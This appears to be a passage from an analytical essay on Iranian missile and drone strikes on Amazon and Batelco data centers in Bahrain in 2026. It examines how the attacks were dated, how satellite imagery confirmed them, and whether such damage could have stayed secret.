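The ceasefire agreement of June 17, which followed the truce in April, collapsed after July 7. During the three weeks of strikes and reprisals that followed, Iran attacked data centers in Bahrain four times. The Guards were the first to announce each attack. On July 21 the news agency Fars, which is close to the Guards, posted on Telegram that cruise missiles had destroyed an Amazon data center, according to it-daily's *Iran Reports "Destruction" of AWS Data Center in Bahrain*. The Guards called the attack retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power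 plant under construction at Darkhovin. They also described the data center as the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no public confirmation of the claim from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the newest entry on Amazon's status page still dated from April 30.

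News reports date the attack on Amazon in Bahrain to July 21, 22 or 24, because Iran struck two different sites on different days. One was a Batelco-run data center at Askar where AWS used some of the servers. METIS's *Missile event in Bahrain on Tue 21st July 2026* (2026), an entry in a log of security incidents, records hits on the building and its electrical substation on both July 18 and July 21. After the July 18 attack, Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target only an "enemy information data center". They first called it Amazon's on July 21, which is probably why many reports start with that date.

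The other site, at Zallaq, belonged to Amazon and was its first data center in the Middle East. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Wed 22nd July 2026* (2026) lists a drone attack on it on 22 July, but only the Guards said the drones had damaged anything important. METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026) lists another attack two days later and says satellite imagery confirmed a hit. The Guards claimed after this second attack to have destroyed "the remnants".

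Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a nonprofit that records political violence worldwide, dates the Askar attacks to July 18 and 21 and the Zallaq attack to July 24, according to ICT Business. The most likely sequence is therefore two strikes on Batelco's site, then an attack on Amazon's site whose effect is uncertain, then a strike that hit Amazon's site. METIS does not name its sources and may have used ACLED's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

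The table sets out all the strikes on data centers whose date and place are reasonably clear.

| Date | Site | Who ran it | Who spoke first | Satellite images | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon, which blamed "objects" | A changed roof at one UAE site, at 3 m | Amazon blamed drones after about 36 hours |
| April 1 | Hamala, Bahrain | Batelco, hosting Amazon equipment | Bahrain's Interior Ministry | None reported | The ministry the same day; Amazon's involvement from a press source by April 2 |
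| July 18 and 21 | Askar, Bahrain | Batelco, hosting Amazon equipment | Revolutionary Guards | Detailed Iranian images; Sentinel-2 | Bloomberg, the week after July 21 |
| July 22 and 24 | Zallaq, Bahrain | Amazon | Revolutionary Guards | Detailed Iranian images; Sentinel-2 | Bloomberg, the following week |

### What the July images proved

The Guards used Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, to release high-resolution satellite images that showed heavy damage at both Askar and Zallaq. These images needed to be treated with caution because earlier in the war an Iranian newspaper had published a fake picture of a damaged base in Bahrain. Leading American companies were apparently still restricting detailed images of the region, so Bloomberg's reporters used free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which were not subject to those limits.

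The European images also showed damage at both sites. Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg analyst with a background in interpreting satellite imagery, said the damaged areas and the apparent timing were consistent with the pictures from Iran. But he said the Sentinel-2 images gave no "insight into the extent of the damage", according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon declined to comment.

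This check could detect a picture of the wrong place or of damage that had never happened, but not an exaggeration of real damage. If someone in Tehran had edited a real image of a scorched roof to show a collapsed one, the blurred European image could have matched both versions.

The damage or burn marks must have been fairly large to show up in the Sentinel-2 images, but they could have been somewhere other than the data hall. The substation at Askar was also a target, and a burned substation would change several pixels even if every computer next door survived.

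It was also hard to tell one strike from another in the images. When satellites pass every five days, the chance that one passes between two attacks is two in five if the attacks are two days apart, as at Zallaq, and three in five if they are three days apart, as at Askar. An older third satellite improves those odds a little, and haze or smoke would reduce them. If no clear image was taken between the two attacks on Zallaq, a later one could show that Iran had hit the site but not whether it had done so on July 22 or July 24. The exact dates therefore depend heavily on the Guards' statements and local reports from the time.

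### How much of this supports the exposure argument

In July, outsiders confirmed damage to two data centers within about two weeks of the first strike, although the owner, the host government and the US government said nothing and the best American images were hard to get. The sites were already known, a European satellite that provides free images passed over them regularly, and a reporter with some expert help could interpret the images. This suggests that a government would struggle to hide visible damage by pressuring its own satellite companies.

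The first news of the attacks came from customers and Amazon in March, a ministry in April and the attacker in July, not from satellites. Satellite images followed in March and July and were used to test those claims. The attacks therefore became known largely because someone with inside knowledge chose to speak.

Amazon disclosed less as the war went on. It described the March damage in some detail, refused to discuss individual strikes in April and added nothing in July. One reason may be that Iran could learn from Amazon's updates which zones it had disabled. Another may be that Amazon's customers no longer needed the information. Amazon had to tell them to move their data in March, and most had left by July. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reported that the July 21 strike had no effect on Amazon's services for that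 reason. If the second explanation is right, companies will be most open about attacks that cut off paying customers, and they would face much less pressure to disclose an attack on a training site with a single customer.

The publicity does not seem to have changed the course of the war either. When Central Command explained its strikes in July, it cited an Iranian attack on American service members in Jordan, which is some evidence that casualties mattered more to Washington than a company's buildings in Bahrain. But the two countries were already bombing each other, so the episode doesn't show how an American president would have reacted to the same damage in peacetime.

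Joint secrecy was never possible, mainly because Iran wanted the attacks to be known. It threatened the companies by name, announced the July strikes itself and published pictures of the results. The strikes could warn other technology firms only if those firms heard about them. American and Bahraini silence in July probably had ordinary motives, such as denying Iran a damage report and not alarming investors, though it may have looked like one side of an agreement to conceal the strikes.

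### If Iran had stayed silent too

It would have made little difference if Iran had stayed silent in March. Customers noticed the outage at once, and Amazon reported the fire and then the drones. People would have blamed Iran because it was openly attacking the UAE.

Without the war, the cause of the same damage would have been much less certain. If a single drone had hit one UAE data center on a quiet night, and the attacker, the Emirati government and Washington had all wanted to hide it, customers would still have lost their services. A satellite image with three-meter resolution would still have shown that the roof had changed, but not why. Amazon could hardly have written about "objects" in peacetime without prompting questions about what they were, so it would have had to blame something like faulty wiring or say that it was investigating. Firefighters and staff might have found pieces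 of the drone, and the secret would then have depended on their silence. The public would almost certainly have known about the fire but might not have learned for a long time that an attack had caused it.

In April, Bahrain blamed Iran a day before the Guards claimed the strike, so here too the attacker's silence would have changed little. If Bahrain had also said nothing about the cause, local reporters would probably still have noticed a fire at the headquarters of the country's largest telecommunications company. Reporters could have connected the fire to the cloud outage through the Financial Times' source and the leaked Amazon memo.

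The July strikes differed because everyone except Iran was already keeping quiet. The Bahrain region had been offline since the spring, so new damage at Zallaq did not interrupt any service customers were using. Batelco may have had other customers at Askar who lost service. People living near either site could have heard explosions, but Bahrain was under repeated attack, so the noise would not have told them that a data center had been hit. Without the Guards' statements, Bloomberg would have had no particular reason to examine those two places.

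The Sentinel-2 images would still have been freely available, and someone surveying damage across Bahrain might have found the burned areas days or months later. Zallaq would have been the easier of the two to overlook, because Amazon was the only company there with anything to report and was already declining to discuss individual strikes. Its September announcement that the region's data were lost would probably not have prompted anyone to look for new damage, since the strikes in March and April already seemed to explain the loss.
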